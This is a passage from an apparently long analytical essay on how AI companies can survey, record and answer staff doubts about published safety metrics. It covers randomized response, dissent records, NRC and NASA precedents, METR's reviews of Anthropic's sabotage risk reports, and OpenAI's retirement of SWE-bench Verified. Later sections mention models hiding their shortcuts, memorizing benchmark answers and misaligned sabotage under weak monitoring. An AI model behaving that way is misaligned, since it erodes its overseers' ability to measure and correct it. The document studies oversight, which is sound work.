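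Anthropic described the survey results as consistent with Mythos Preview not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. In *Claude Mythos The System Card*, Mowshowitz asked why that was the question. His next sentence contains a stray "not", but a commenter took him to mean that the results should have to be inconsistent with the model being a replacement, and they aren't. Five of 18 colleagues gave that possibility even odds or better, so their answers can hardly rule it out.

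The system card for the following model, Claude Opus 4.7, included a longer survey about Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz reports in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that most respondents did not expect the model to become a full replacement. They put it at almost 50/50 on ambiguous week-long tasks and thought it would probably manage those with a clear scope. Asking separately about different kinds of task is an improvement, because a single question about a very demanding threshold can hide how close people think a model is to meeting it.

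When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, it again rated the risk from automated research as low. This time it could also cite outside evidence, reporting that the findings from METR's testing were consistent with that rating.

### Designing a survey of doubts

The Opus 4.6 survey is a useful guide to what a survey about safety metrics should avoid.

| Feature | Opus 4.6 survey | Less distorting alternative |
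|---|---|---|
| Title | Names the safety level at stake | "Survey on Opus 4.6" |
| Introduction to the main question | Capabilities "that we don't expect to see" | "What do you expect the model to be able to do in three months?" |
| Lowest possible answer | Below 50% | Any percentage from 0 to 100 |
| Follow-up | Five people whose answers implied higher risk | Everyone, with the same questions |
| Who could link answers to names | Anthropic | An outside collector |
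| Summary in the risk report | None of the 16 believed it | Every original and revised answer |

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether staff believe the score in the earlier invented example, where a company reports that its model refused 99% of 2,000 harmful requests. "Do you have concerns about our safety testing?" would be a poor question. The wording implies that the respondent might be a troublemaker, and a yes could refer to many things, such as the automatic grader or the chief executive.

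To keep questions neutral, an investigator can specify the metric and let respondents give their own estimates. To learn whether staff doubt the published number, the investigator could ask, "If you reread all 2,000 replies yourself, what percentage would you count as refusals?" To learn whether they doubt that it reflects real use, the investigator could ask, "When real users make harmful requests, what percentage do you think the model refuses?" If the published rate is 99%, an employee who answers 99% and then 80% trusts the measurement but doubts that it reflects real use. A separate question about the release would avoid counting people as doubters just because they think the company should have waited.

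When a question is about how likely an event is, respondents should be able to give any probability. METR recommended this, or at least an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". Words are a poor substitute because one person may use "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 40%. Many people also struggle to distinguish very small percentages, so it may help to include odds such as 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The investigator can later check the forecasts against what happened. If events that staff gave a 10% chance happen a third of the time, readers should be cautious about their next 10% forecast.

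METR also wanted Anthropic to describe what access participants had to the model and for how long. A survey about a metric can similarly ask whether respondents have worked on the test, read its transcripts or only seen the score. If 30% of all staff doubt a figure but 80% of those who read the transcripts do, the second number is more informative.

The investigator should write the follow-up rules before seeing any answers. For example, everyone could restate the claim in their own words, and anyone who gets it wrong could receive the same written clarification and a chance to revise their answer. The investigator would keep both the original and revised answers. If 12 people move towards trusting the metric and 10 move away from it, the question was probably confusing. If 12 move towards trust and nobody moves away, the clarification may have been leading, or the original question may have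 exaggerated the problem. The investigator would have to reread the question and the clarification to find out.

An outside collector, such as a university team, can keep names away from the employer. Anthropic could contact particular people about their answers, so its staff must have known that someone at the company could see who said what. It is hard to ask follow-up questions anonymously, because a collector who can contact respondents again can usually identify them. The simplest solution is to include the clarifying questions in the original questionnaire. Alternatively, each respondent can log in again with a random code, as long as no record links codes to names. The company should also confirm in writing that its confidentiality agreements allow staff to take part.

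The published report should include the exact wording of the questions, the number of people invited, the number who replied and the full distribution of answers. Suppose the collector invites 200 people, 120 reply, and 36 of them doubt the score. The headline figure would be 30%. But if none of the 80 who did not reply had doubts, the true share would be 18%, and if all of them did, it would be 58%. Those extremes are unlikely, but readers can't calculate them unless they know how many people were invited.

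The survey should also ask what percentage of colleagues the respondent thinks share each view. This can reveal pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what their colleagues privately think. If 30% of staff doubt a score but the average guess is 10%, publishing both numbers may by itself make people more willing to talk. Someone afraid to admit a doubt may also express it indirectly by reporting that half the team has one, though such guesses are only a rough check on the direct answers.

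### Randomized response

Some employees will not trust any promise of confidentiality. Randomized response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects them by adding chance to their answers. In one common version, each respondent privately flips two coins before answering a yes-or-no question such as "Do you think the published refusal rate is too high?"

Each respondent flips two coins. If the first lands heads, the respondent answers truthfully. If it lands tails, the respondent says yes if the second coin lands heads and no if it lands tails. On average, half the respondents answer truthfully, a quarter have to say yes and a quarter have to say no. Because nobody else sees the coins, a respondent who says yes can always attribute the answer to them.

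The investigator cannot tell who has a doubt but can estimate how many people do. If *d* is the true share of doubters and *y* is the share who say yes, then

*y* = 0.5*d* + 0.25

and so *d* = 2*y* − 0.5. If 80 of 200 people say yes, *y* is 40% and the estimated share of doubters is 30%.

The added chance makes the estimate less precise. With 30% true doubters, the standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, is

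2 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / *n*)

With randomized response, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for 200 people and 24 points for 16. An ordinary question that everyone answered honestly would have a standard error of about 3 points with 200 people, so randomized response requires between four and five times as many respondents for the same precision.

With only 16 people, the formula can give an impossible result. If three say yes, the estimate is 2 × 0.1875 − 0.5, or −12.5%. When 30% of staff have doubts, a sample of 16 has about a 7% chance of producing a negative estimate.

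The protection is only partial. Staff with doubts say yes 75% of the time, and staff without doubts say yes 25% of the time. If a manager knows that 30% of staff have doubts and then sees an employee's yes, the chance that this employee has doubts rises to 56%. A no reduces it to 12.5%. Changing the odds so that fewer people answer truthfully would protect staff better but make the estimate even less precise.

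People also have to follow the instructions. An employee who trusts the score may dislike saying it is wrong, and may answer no even when the coin toss requires a yes. If a fifth of those required to say yes answer no instead, the share of yeses falls from 40% to 35% and the estimated share of doubters from 30% to 20%. A practice round with a harmless question can help people understand the method.

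There is some evidence that randomized response works on sensitive subjects. The political scientists Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro tested it after a 2011 referendum on abortion in Mississippi, where they could compare survey estimates with the official count. Direct questions substantially underestimated the vote against the measure, and randomized response came much closer. But they surveyed voters, who did not have to worry about their employer's reaction.

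### List experiments

A list experiment hides each person's answer inside a total. The investigator randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group receives a list of harmless statements and reports only how many of them are true, without saying which. The other group receives the same list with one sensitive statement added. A list for laboratory staff might read:

- I have changed teams in the past year.
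- I have read the whole of our latest system card.
- I usually work from home on Fridays.
- I have written test items for a benchmark.
- I think our published refusal rate is too high. (second group only)

Because people are assigned to the groups at random, the harmless statements should add about the same amount to both averages. The difference between the averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement. If the average is 2.4 with that statement and 2.1 without it, the estimate is 0.3, or 30%.

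This method is even less precise, because answers to the harmless statements also vary. With 100 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the totals, the standard error of the difference is √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 0.14. A company could report that "30% of staff distrust the refusal rate", but the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2% to 58%, so the data would hardly distinguish a few skeptics from a majority. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side would take nearly 800 people in each group.

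The choice of harmless statements affects both privacy and precision. If all four are true of someone in the second group, an answer of five reveals the person's doubt, so they may say four to hide it. An answer of zero shows that the person has no doubt, which is usually less dangerous to reveal. It helps to include one statement that is true of almost nobody and two that are rarely both true of the same person, such as working from home on Fridays and usually being in the office that day. Totals then vary less from person to person, which also narrows the interval. A colleague who knows which harmless statements are true of someone can still work out whether that person has doubts by subtraction, so statements about private habits protect people better than statements about their jobs.

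The table compares the standard errors of the three approaches if 30% of staff have doubts, everyone follows the instructions, and the totals in the list experiment have a standard deviation of 1.

| Total respondents | Honest answers to a direct question | Randomized response | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11 points | 24 points | 50 points |
| 200 | 3 points | 7 points | 14 points |
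| 1,000 | 1 point | 3 points | 6 points |

### When the team is too small

The people who know most about a safety metric often belong to a team of five or ten, which is far too few for indirect methods such as randomized response. Suppose fear makes half of all doubters deny their doubts when asked directly, so that a true share of 30% looks like 15%. With 200 respondents, randomized response is clearly better, because its typical error is 7 points, while the direct question is off by about 15. With 16 respondents, the direct question is more accurate despite the false denials. Its typical error, including their effect, is about 17 points, compared with 24 for randomized response.

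Small numbers also weaken the protection. Suppose all five members of a team say yes in a randomized survey. That result is 3⁵, or 243, times as likely if all five have doubts as if none do. A manager who sees it will suspect everyone, even though each person can still say the coins determined their answer. Even if the collector withholds a team's figure, anyone can work it out by subtraction if the figures for the whole company and every other team are published.

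Surveying the whole company can hide the doubts of the few people who understand a metric. Suppose six out of 200 employees understand the automatic grader, and all six think it is faulty. If everyone else trusts the score, a perfectly accurate survey will show that 3% of staff have doubts. Managers might find that reassuring, although everyone in a position to know believes the score is wrong.

When a team is small, an investigator should look for reasons for distrust that someone can check, rather than try to estimate a percentage. An outside interviewer can speak to people separately and ask each of them the same question, such as "What is the most likely way for this score to be wrong?" Everyone has to name something, so naming a weakness does not mark anyone as disloyal. The interviews should cover the whole team, or people in several teams, so that managers cannot identify a source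 by seeing who was interviewed.

The interviewer then looks for evidence that does not depend on who supplied the lead. In the invented example, 60 of the 1,980 replies that the grader counted as refusals went on to give the harmful instructions. An interviewer who hears about this can ask for a random sample of 100 of those 1,980 replies and have outsiders reread them. The sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of the 60. The request looks like an ordinary quality check, and the interviewer can make it for every score in the system card. If the outsiders find the fault, the interviewer can report it without revealing which engineer mentioned it.

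Some doubts cannot be checked this way, such as a general feeling that the attackers did not try hard enough. For these, the interviewer can combine accounts from several releases or companies and report the ones that recur. This protects the people interviewed, but it makes their doubts harder to connect to any particular metric. The questionnaire AIWI designed for staff at six AI companies involves the same trade-off, since AIWI does not plan to compare the companies.

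A report on a small team should give counts and describe who took part, as in "four of the five evaluators who worked on the test thought the grader was too lenient". If the employer will read the report, even that may reveal too much, and it may be better to publish only the fault and the result of the check. Before publication, the interviewer should show each participant the sentence that summarizes their view. If Anthropic had done this with its 16 participants, the one who never answered directly could have corrected the count.

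## Recording and answering dissent before a metric is published

A survey can show that staff doubt a safety metric, but nobody has to act on the result. The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off told colleagues before the launch, but they didn't say what they expected to go wrong, so managers had little to check. A dissent record is meant to fix both problems. Staff write down their doubts about a figure as predictions that others can check, and the organization must answer in writing before it publishes the figure. The procedure below is a proposal, based largely on parts that other organizations already use.

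### The dissent record

The company sends the draft claim and the number to everyone who worked on the test. Each person replies that they have a doubt, have no doubt, or have not looked closely enough to tell. Anyone with a doubt states what people would observe if the metric were wrong, by what date, and how likely they think that is.

In the earlier invented example, a company claims 99% refusal because its automatic grader counted 1,980 refusals in 2,000 replies. The engineer who maintains the grader thinks about 60 of those refusals went on to give the harmful instructions. She could predict that outsiders who reread a random 500 of the 1,980 will find at least ten such replies. Ten in 500 would imply about 40 in all, and a true refusal rate of 97%. The sample has about a 95% chance of containing ten or more if 60 replies are faulty, but under a 2% chance if only 20 are. At two minutes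 a reply, the rereading would take about 17 hours.

Someone outside the metric's team must then reply in writing and either arrange to check the predicted observation or explain why the result would not affect the claim. A reply such as "The team has full confidence in the grader" would not count, because it doesn't address the predicted observation.

If the two still disagree, both statements go to the person who decides on publication, and that person records a decision and the reasons for it. The decision-maker should not be responsible for meeting the launch date. The company summarizes any unresolved dissent beside the figure in the system card. It also commits in advance to withdrawing the figure if a set limit is exceeded, such as ten faulty replies, so that nobody can argue afterwards that 12 is close enough.

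| Entry | Who writes it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Metric's team | "99% refusal of harmful requests" |
| Prediction | Engineer | At least 10 faulty replies in 500, 70% likely, by March 14 |
| Reply | Evaluator on another team | "I expect two or three. I have arranged the rereading." |
| Decision | Head of the release committee | Publish now, because the company can correct the card within a day |
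| Note beside the figure | Head of the release committee | "One evaluator expects a manual check to lower this to about 97%." |
| Withdrawal trigger | Head of the release committee | 10 or more faulty replies |
| Outcome | Outside readers | 16 found, figure withdrawn on March 12 |

The probability shows how seriously the engineer takes her own doubt, and scoring her forecasts over time helps others decide how seriously to take it. A common score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event happened, the engineer's 70% would score 0.09 and a colleague's 10% would score 0.81, where lower is better. One forecast proves very little, but 30 would start to show whose doubts tend to be right.

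Some worthwhile doubts will not fit this format. A tester who can say only that a model seems odd should still be able to file that concern, and a coordinator can help turn it into a prediction. If they can't find one, the company could give the tester two more days with the model. Rejecting the entry would discard the kind of warning OpenAI received about GPT-4o.

### How much silence is worth

Managers may take a record with no objections as a sign that a metric is sound, but whether they should depends on how freely staff speak. Suppose a company has 1,000 metrics and one in ten fails, meaning that a later check shows the figure or the conclusion to be wrong. Staff voice doubts about 80% of the metrics that fail and 20% of those that hold. At a second company, fear cuts both rates by three quarters, to 20% and 5%.

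| | Staff speak freely | Staff are afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Failing metrics that draw a doubt | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Sound metrics that draw a doubt | 180 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Chance of failure after a doubt | 80 ÷ 260 = 31% | 20 ÷ 65 = 31% |
| Chance of failure after silence | 20 ÷ 740 = 3% | 80 ÷ 935 = 9% |

A doubt is equally informative in both companies, because fear suppressed correct and mistaken doubts in the same proportion. Silence lowers the estimated chance of failure from 10% to 3% in the first company but only to 9% in the second, where it is hardly evidence at all. Yet anyone who counted objections would think the second company healthier, because it has 65 instead of 260.

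Fear may suppress some doubts more than others. People might still mention small problems but keep quiet about one that could stop a launch. If staff voiced doubts about 20% of failing metrics and 20% of sound ones, neither a doubt nor silence would indicate whether a metric was sound.

A company cannot calculate these rates from its records, because the records omit doubts that nobody voiced. After a metric fails, the company can have someone from outside ask the people who worked on it whether they doubted it and whether they said so. It could also tell staff that it will occasionally plant a fault in a draft metric, then count how many of the people who should notice the fault speak up. It would have to remove the fault before publication.

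### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives staff two formal ways to disagree with it. Employees assigned to review a draft document can use the Non-Concurrence Process (Lochbaum, 2015, *Chillin' at the NRC*). Of the two, this is closer to dissent before publication. Once the agency has settled its position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion under rules set out in a management directive (NRC, 2023).

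The submitter must identify the position, explain the disagreement, describe what could happen if the NRC does not change course, and propose alternatives. The submitter also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low, but does not have to give a probability or a test. A panel, normally of three experts, then reviews the case. If the submitter has suggested panelists, one of them should normally be on the panel. Panelists should have no authority over the submitter and, as far as possible, should not have helped form the disputed position. The panel first agrees with the submitter on a written summary of the issues, which makes the agency less likely to address an issue the submitter did not raise. The panel should not consider the submitter's motives or qualifications.

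The panel only advises. The director of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision and must explain it, but may have an interest in defending the office's work. Employees can appeal to a higher level, but contractors cannot. Someone who wants to stay unidentified can have a manager file for them, but the program does not cover fully anonymous submissions. When the case closes, the NRC can publish the file if the submitter has asked it to consider doing so.

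The NRC aims to finish within 135 business days, which is about six months:

- 10 days to screen the submission
- 10 days to try to settle the matter informally
- 10 days to form a panel
- 75 days for the panel's report
- 30 days for the decision

An appeal can add another 77. This timetable would be too slow for AI companies. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and published the system card for GPT-6 Astra about eight weeks later, when the panel would still have been reviewing any doubt about Sol's figures.

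The best evidence on how the two routes work is an internal review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018). It gathered more than 400 concerns from earlier assessments, written comments and interviews with managers, staff and outsiders, including power companies and the Union of Concerned Scientists. People who had filed dissents mostly worried that the processes did not work, while the managers who ruled on the dissents mostly worried about how long the processes took. The NRC's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but could not be used to test the others.

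Harrison reports that interviewees broadly agreed that the number of filings does not measure success, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. They also agreed that the NRC would keep both routes even if no filing ever changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing. That is a respectable reason, but an organization that reasons this way might not notice if its procedure had become a formality.

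Harrison argued that a bad experience can deter the submitter and any colleagues who hear about it from raising something important later. The 2018 review recommended handling minor or repeated issues faster and drawing on a pool of experts to assess new ones. The 2023 rules include both an informal "rapid resolution" stage and such a pool. Former commissioners, senior leaders and staff were still discussing how to improve both routes at a workshop that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) held in June 2025.

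### Formal dissent at NASA

NASA separates authority over a program's cost and schedule from authority over its engineering and safety, so a safety engineer does not depend on the program manager for a ruling. Under its rules for managing space flight programs, the two sides of a dispute write a joint statement of the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and their recommendations. The statement goes to the next level of management on both sides, with notice to the level above, and an unresolved dispute can rise as far as NASA's administrator. A joint statement would suit disputes about metrics well, because an engineer and a manager who disagree about a refusal rate can usually agree on how many replies people have read by hand.

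In 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, formally recommended against flying the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned part of its fuel tank. They worried that foam insulation could break off, as it had before the loss of Columbia in 2003. Their recorded dissent reached NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, who overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait for rescue on the International Space Station. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that this protected the crew and did not appeal. Discovery returned safely that July.

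Like the shuttle's safe flights before Challenger, Discovery's return proves little about the risk. But the public knew who had objected, why, and what answer they received.

There is little evidence that the process makes NASA's decisions better. According to a comparison of agencies that Harrison used, NASA measured the program's performance only through a set of questions in its safety culture surveys. The same comparison found that survey results improved at the Food and Drug Administration's drug center after it made differing opinions much more visible. The surveys measured how staff felt, not whether the center approved safer drugs. The drug center also requires a decision-maker who goes against a recommendation to write a memo explaining why, and an AI company could adopt this rule immediately.

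### Premortems

NASA's and the NRC's procedures depend on someone already having a doubt and being willing to raise it. A premortem helps people come up with doubts. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article. A leader tells the team to imagine that its project has failed badly. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down why, and then they take turns reading out their reasons.

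For the invented refusal rate, the leader might say, "It is September, and a newspaper has just shown that our 99% was wrong. What happened?" The engineer can mention the grader without accusing anyone, because the leader has asked everyone to explain a failure. The team can then turn the most plausible reasons into predictions for the dissent record.

The evidence for premortems is weaker than their popularity suggests. In a 1989 study, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington examined how many reasons people gave, and of what kind, when they imagined that an event had already happened. They did not examine whether the reasons were correct, although Klein cited the study when he wrote that this exercise makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins found that a premortem reduced people's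 confidence in a plan more than alternatives such as listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident. Still, a premortem takes less than an hour, so it can be worthwhile even if it finds few faults.

### Company prediction markets

In a prediction market, staff bet on what will happen by trading contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of the event at about 30%. Part of the appeal is that bets may reveal bad news that employees would not tell a manager.

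Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, examined markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. At Ford, employees with relevant expertise used a market to forecast weekly sales of particular vehicles, and the company's experts forecast the same numbers. The market's mean squared error (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome) was 25% lower than the experts', which makes a typical error about 13% smaller. If the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so the market's advantage is likely but not certain.

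Google invited all its employees to bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, and showed the betting prices on its internal home page. In one case, Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive for a new project, and staff bet heavily that it would fail again. At a company-wide meeting, a senior executive joked about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company." Google changed its plans for the new team and the kind of candidate it wanted, and filled the post that quarter. Of these examples, this one comes closest to showing that staff doubts improved a result, but it is a single anecdote, and Cowgill had helped create the markets.

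Google employees who bet on their own or their friends' projects in the company's prediction markets tended to be optimistic, and their trades did not reliably make or lose money. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. A company checking a safety metric should therefore ask experienced people outside the metric's team as well as those who built it. The 2013 version of the paper found optimism in some markets at both Google and Ford. The published version, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), singles out Google's optimism as the most notable inefficiency and reports that such errors generally shrank over time. A new market on safety metrics might also start out too optimistic.

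Prediction markets are harder to apply to safety metrics than to car sales. Ford learned its true sales every week, while a company may never learn that a safety metric was wrong, so a contract would have to pay out on a scheduled check, such as rereading 500 replies. Google kept some projects out of its markets because they were too confidential, and much safety testing would raise the same problem. A market also needs more traders than a team of eight can provide, and one of the eight might be able to influence the result. Nobody could tell from a price of 30 cents what is wrong with the grader. The companies later discontinued their markets, so accuracy was evidently not enough to sustain them. A small team could get much of the benefit without trading by writing forecasts in the dissent record.

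### Anthropic's internal stress-testing review

In 2025 Anthropic had its own Alignment Stress-Testing team write a formal critique of a safety report and published the two together. The report found that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions by a misaligned model that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic says it let the team read all the text removed from the public version and asked it to comment on whether the removals were appropriate. Anthropic then edited the report in response to the team's review and another by METR.

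In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes how the review team checked the report's facts, did its own analysis of many of the results, and disagreed with some of the framing but not with the conclusion. Anthropic stated publicly that the report's core team did not endorse every concern the reviewers had raised, and that more discussion could have resolved some disagreements. It chose to publish without waiting for consensus. Readers could therefore see that colleagues had challenged the argument, which is rarely possible with a refusal rate.

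METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a good template for recording such challenges. METR graded each issue as minor, significant or critical, with critical meaning severe enough to make the reviewers reject the main conclusion. A previous version listed 17 minor and six significant issues, which is much more informative for a decision-maker than a count of 23 objections. Anthropic dealt with many of these, so the published version lists nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new.

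METR also recommended that Anthropic identify which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong, and make more predictions about models' performance in advance. Both suggestions would make a risk report more like a dissent record. Anthropic had said that its staff did not understand the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability of catastrophe, but they might still be able to predict smaller things, such as how often a monitor will miss a planted act of sabotage.

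The exercise did not test what happens when an internal team opposes a release. Anthropic had already deployed Opus 4, and its safety policy did not yet require the report, so a harsh review would have been embarrassing but would not have delayed a launch. The procedure has at least continued. METR (2026) received a draft of the stress-testing team's review of the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6.

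Internal review also failed to catch one error. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Pressure of this kind made Google's model less open about its shortcuts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report*, a LessWrong post, quotes the company's explanation that "internal miscommunications" had become clear only in response to METR's questions. A record of internal dissent would not have caught the error if nobody inside the company doubted the original claim.

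### OpenAI's retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The last step of the procedure is to withdraw a metric publicly, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. The benchmark consists of 500 real software problems, each with tests that check whether a model's fix works. It measures ability, but it also bore on safety. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explained that completing software tasks unaided was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the company's safety framework.

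By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on February 23, describes the company's investigation. OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Most often, the tests required details the problem never mentioned, such as the exact name of a function, and so rejected correct solutions.

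If those 82 problems were impossible, the highest honest score would be about 84%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, probably because models had seen the answers in training. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some original fixes or problem details from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to do the same.

Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. Memorized answers have the opposite effect. OpenAI did not estimate the net effect or revisit the risk ratings that had used the benchmark. A full retirement notice would list the earlier conclusions that relied on the metric and indicate which still hold.

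OpenAI also recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, after checking it for memorized answers but before auditing its tasks in the same way. The next day a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen problems. Many tests barely checked whether the requested feature worked, and one could be passed only with a wrong answer. The post begged developers not to switch. A commenter who had audited the whole benchmark estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and had reported this to the maintainers but got no reply.

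OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's report on its own audit, estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI's automated review identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and its human reviewers identified 249.

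The LessWrong post was right that the benchmark was badly flawed, and it was public 134 days before the retraction. OpenAI credits its own audit and does not say whether the post prompted it. If a rule had required someone to reply to specific, checkable doubts, the company could have reread the same 100 problems in March. Epoch AI took a less drastic approach to the older benchmark by putting the word "Flawed" beside its name on the *SWE-bench Verified* page, so anyone who looks up a score there also sees the warning.

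### False alarms, delay and empty ritual

Most doubts will turn out to be wrong, even in an organization where staff judge well. In the invented company where people speak freely, 180 of the 260 doubts concern sound metrics. If each doubt takes three working days to check, the company spends 780 days to find 80 faults, or nearly ten days per fault. That is little time for finding a fault in a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, but a lot for one that would move a refusal rate by a tenth of a point.

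The company can limit the work by ranking doubts before checking them, as the NRC now does. The ranking should depend on how much the figure would change, whether a decision depends on it, and whether the company could reverse that decision. A doubt about a hosted model's refusal rate can often wait until after release, with a note beside the figure. A doubt about a model with publicly downloadable weights should come first, because the company cannot recall the model after release.

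It is harder to prevent people from recording dissent as a ritual. If managers require a doubt from every evaluator, they will get entries such as "more languages would be useful", each with a polite reply. As with tests that may be for show, a reviewer can count how many of the last 50 records changed anything, and read a few replies to see whether they address the predictions. The reviewer can also check the predictions themselves, because an evaluator who never predicts anything that could embarrass the company has probably learned to fill in the form safely.

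### When the experts disagree

Some disputes will remain after an honest reply because experts differ. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals from 1 to 5, and used the scores to infer which of two proposals each researcher preferred. For the 92 pairs in their final benchmark, they estimated that another researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

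Those were the easy cases, because Baig and colleagues had kept only pairs where the researcher felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Before any discussion or filtering, estimated agreement was 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. It rose to 68% when researchers had discussed their disagreements with a partner and the benchmark's makers counted only strongly confident judgments. Agreement was always measured between researchers who had not been partners, so the rise does not simply reflect people persuading each other. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

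Judging a published score differs from choosing between research proposals because a score often comes with data that can settle the matter. But the results are still a reason not to let one reviewer dismiss a doubt about something as open to interpretation as a "low" risk rating. If each reviewer had a 77% chance of being right and their errors were unrelated, a majority of three would be right about 87% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because reviewers can agree and still be wrong, and those at one company probably share some blind spots.

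A simple improvement is to have the doubter and the replier each write down a probability for the disputed claim before and after a half-hour discussion. If the gap closes because one of them had misread the claim, the dispute is resolved. If the engineer still says 70% and the evaluator still says 10%, the company should publish both numbers beside the figure and proceed with the rereading.

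## Using outside reviewers and legal protection

An internal record of dissent helps outsiders only if the company lets them see it. An outside reviewer with access to drafts, data and staff can find doubts the company hasn't published, and whistleblower law can protect an employee who takes those doubts to a regulator. But the company usually decides what a reviewer may examine and publish, and the laws mostly protect employees who report danger or lawbreaking, while many misleading scores involve neither.

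### How METR questioned Anthropic's claims

METR described its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report in enough detail for others to copy the method. On August 20, Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft that marked the passages it planned to remove and gave their replacement text. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Anthropic asked the team to comment on the argument and on whether the removals were justified. METR thought the removals were justified but recommended summarizing some of the missing information about how the models differed in capability, and Anthropic added details to the public version.

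METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions to confirm or deny with a short explanation. One was that the company knew of no reason why the model's evaluation results would be particularly misleading, beyond what everyone knows about such tests. Another was that it had told METR everything researchers would consider essential for judging the model's most dangerous abilities. An employee may find it hard to answer "Do you trust our metrics?" but can say whether statements like these are false. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the company's answers.

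To check those answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on its Slack, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, who described nothing substantially inconsistent with the checklist. If one in five knowledgeable employees knew that an answer was wrong, METR would have a 20% chance of finding out by interviewing one of them at random, and an 89% chance by interviewing ten.

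METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy related to sabotage. That answer covers only reports of noncompliance, so an evaluator who thought a score was misleading but did not think anyone had broken the policy might never have filed one.

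The checklist revealed Anthropic's miscommunication about training pressure on the model's written reasoning without any employee having to come forward. The people who knew about the training may not have known what the company had told METR. Reviewers should ask about such pressure again for each new model. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, has a heading about exposing models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

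METR had to take some answers on trust. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into one model than another, even though the argument that the newer model was not dramatically more capable drew on those estimates.

In 2026, METR reviewed two reports on Claude Opus 4.6. In March, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, it found several supporting claims weak and noted minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. In May, METR criticized the staff survey and objected that Anthropic had only tried to rule out full automation of research. It argued that progress could still speed up dangerously if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction.

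In both March and May, METR based its conclusion partly on the model's record of uneventful public use. A reviewer has no such record when assessing a model before its release or a model kept inside the company.

### The reviews of October and November 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered more capable models, and METR judged its misalignment section more harshly. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public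 version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

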